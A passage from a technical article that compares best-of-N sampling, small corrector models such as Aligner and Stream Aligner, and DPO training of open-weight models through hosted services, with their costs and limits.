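Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. Going from 1 to 4 samples raises the figure in the third column by 30 percentage points, while going from 16 to 128 raises it by about 5 and costs another $504. If users can wait, Google's batch service halves these prices. A developer can also stop sampling as soon as an answer scores above a set threshold.

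In the 2023 dialogue experiments, a single answer from the DPO-trained model did about as well as the best of 128 sampled answers. DPO builds the improvement into the weights during training, whereas best-of-N sampling has to generate and compare N answers for every request.

Best-of-N sampling can't produce an answer that the model practically never writes. If only 1% of its answers have the desired quality, 16 samples include at least one such answer about 15% of the time. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues proved that quality can also fall as N grows, a problem called over-optimization, and proposed a more cautious rule for choosing among the samples that avoids this decline. A developer using the ordinary method should have people compare results at several values of N before choosing N.

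### Correcting the answer afterwards

*Aligner* (Ji et al., 2024) trains a small model to correct a large model's answers. The small model reads the question and the API's answer, then writes an improved version. Its training data consists of questions, each with an original answer and a corrected one. It first learns to copy answers that are already good, so that it doesn't rewrite everything, and then learns to make corrections.

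A preference pair can be such an example, with the rejected answer as the original and the chosen one as the correction. This probably works best if the chosen answer is a revision of the rejected one. If two models wrote the answers independently, the corrector learns to replace the text instead of repairing it.

The same corrector can work with different large models, and Ji and colleagues tested theirs with 11. A corrector with 2 billion parameters raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 55.0% to 58.3%, a small gain on a chat benchmark for a model from 2024. A corrector this small can fix tone, format or missing warnings, but it's more likely to damage than improve a difficult proof or a long program, so developers should check accuracy separately from style.

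A successor called Stream Aligner (2025) corrects each sentence as the large model writes it. The large model then continues from the corrected text, so an early correction can affect the rest of the answer. An 8-billion-parameter corrector improved the mathematics results of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct by 3.5%. But the method needs an API that can continue a partly written answer, and the Gemini models released in July 2026 don't allow this.

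Using a corrector means generating one extra answer with a small model, which takes far less compute than generating 15 extra answers with a large one. But users have to wait for both models, and with the original method the corrector can't start until the large model has finished.

### Running DPO on an open-weight model instead

A developer who can't tune a closed model can run DPO on an open-weight one and use that instead. Training it on their own hardware takes anything from one consumer graphics card to a small cluster, depending on the model's size and whether they use LoRA.

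Training services let customers train a model without owning the hardware. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, provides four functions, which sample text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the result. The customer writes the training loop and the loss. For DPO, the loop would repeat the gradient and update steps over the preference pairs, using reference log-probabilities computed beforehand.

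This gives a customer nearly as much freedom as owning the hardware. The customer can choose the loss, and can add a likelihood term or length normalization by changing a few lines of code. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (October 15, 2026), the service covered open-weight models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Other services offer DPO as a simple hosted job. Together AI runs ready-made DPO jobs on open models, and its *Together Post-Training* describes a product for customers who write their own training loop. Amazon offers managed DPO for popular open models as well as Nova. Because anyone can download an open base model, a project can continue after one service retires that model, provided the customer can export the trained weights or has kept the pairs and settings needed to repeat the training.

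The open-weight model has to be good enough at the task before DPO. To test this fairly, the developer can give it and the closed model the same few hundred real prompts, with the best instructions they can write for each model, and have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. DPO could plausibly close the gap if the open model loses mainly on tone, length or format, but it helps less if the model loses because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. DPO likewise helped the larger Olmo 3 model most in general chat.

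Pairs collected from the closed model's answers are off-policy for the open one. The developer can keep the prompts, have the open model write new answers and get those labelled. Labelling 10,000 pairs with an AI judge costs roughly $5 to $600 at most of the prices given earlier. Using the open model's own answers also avoids training on the closed model's text, which the provider's terms may restrict.

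The choice between training and the workarounds often depends on the number of requests. At the Gemini 3.8 Flash prices above, choosing the best of four answers adds $13.50 per 1,000 requests. A service with 1,000 requests a month would spend an extra $162 a year, less than most teams would spend on setting up and testing a DPO run. At a million requests a month, the extra cost would be $13,500 a month, and switching to a trained model could pay off quickly.
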